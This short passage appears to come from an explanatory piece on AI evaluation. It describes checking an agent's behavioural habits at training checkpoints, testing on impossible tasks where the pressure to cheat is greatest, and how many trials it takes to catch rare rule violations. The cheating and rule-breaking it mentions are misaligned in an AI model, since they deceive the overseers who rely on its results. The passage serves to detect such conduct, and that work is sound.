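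Measuring style at checkpoints can let developers notice a change in time to return to an earlier copy or change the rewards, though it doesn't preserve the style by itself. The tests should include impossible tasks, where the pressure to cheat is greatest, and should record each habit separately. They also need many trials to catch rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases, about 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, and at a rate of 0.1% it takes about 3,000.
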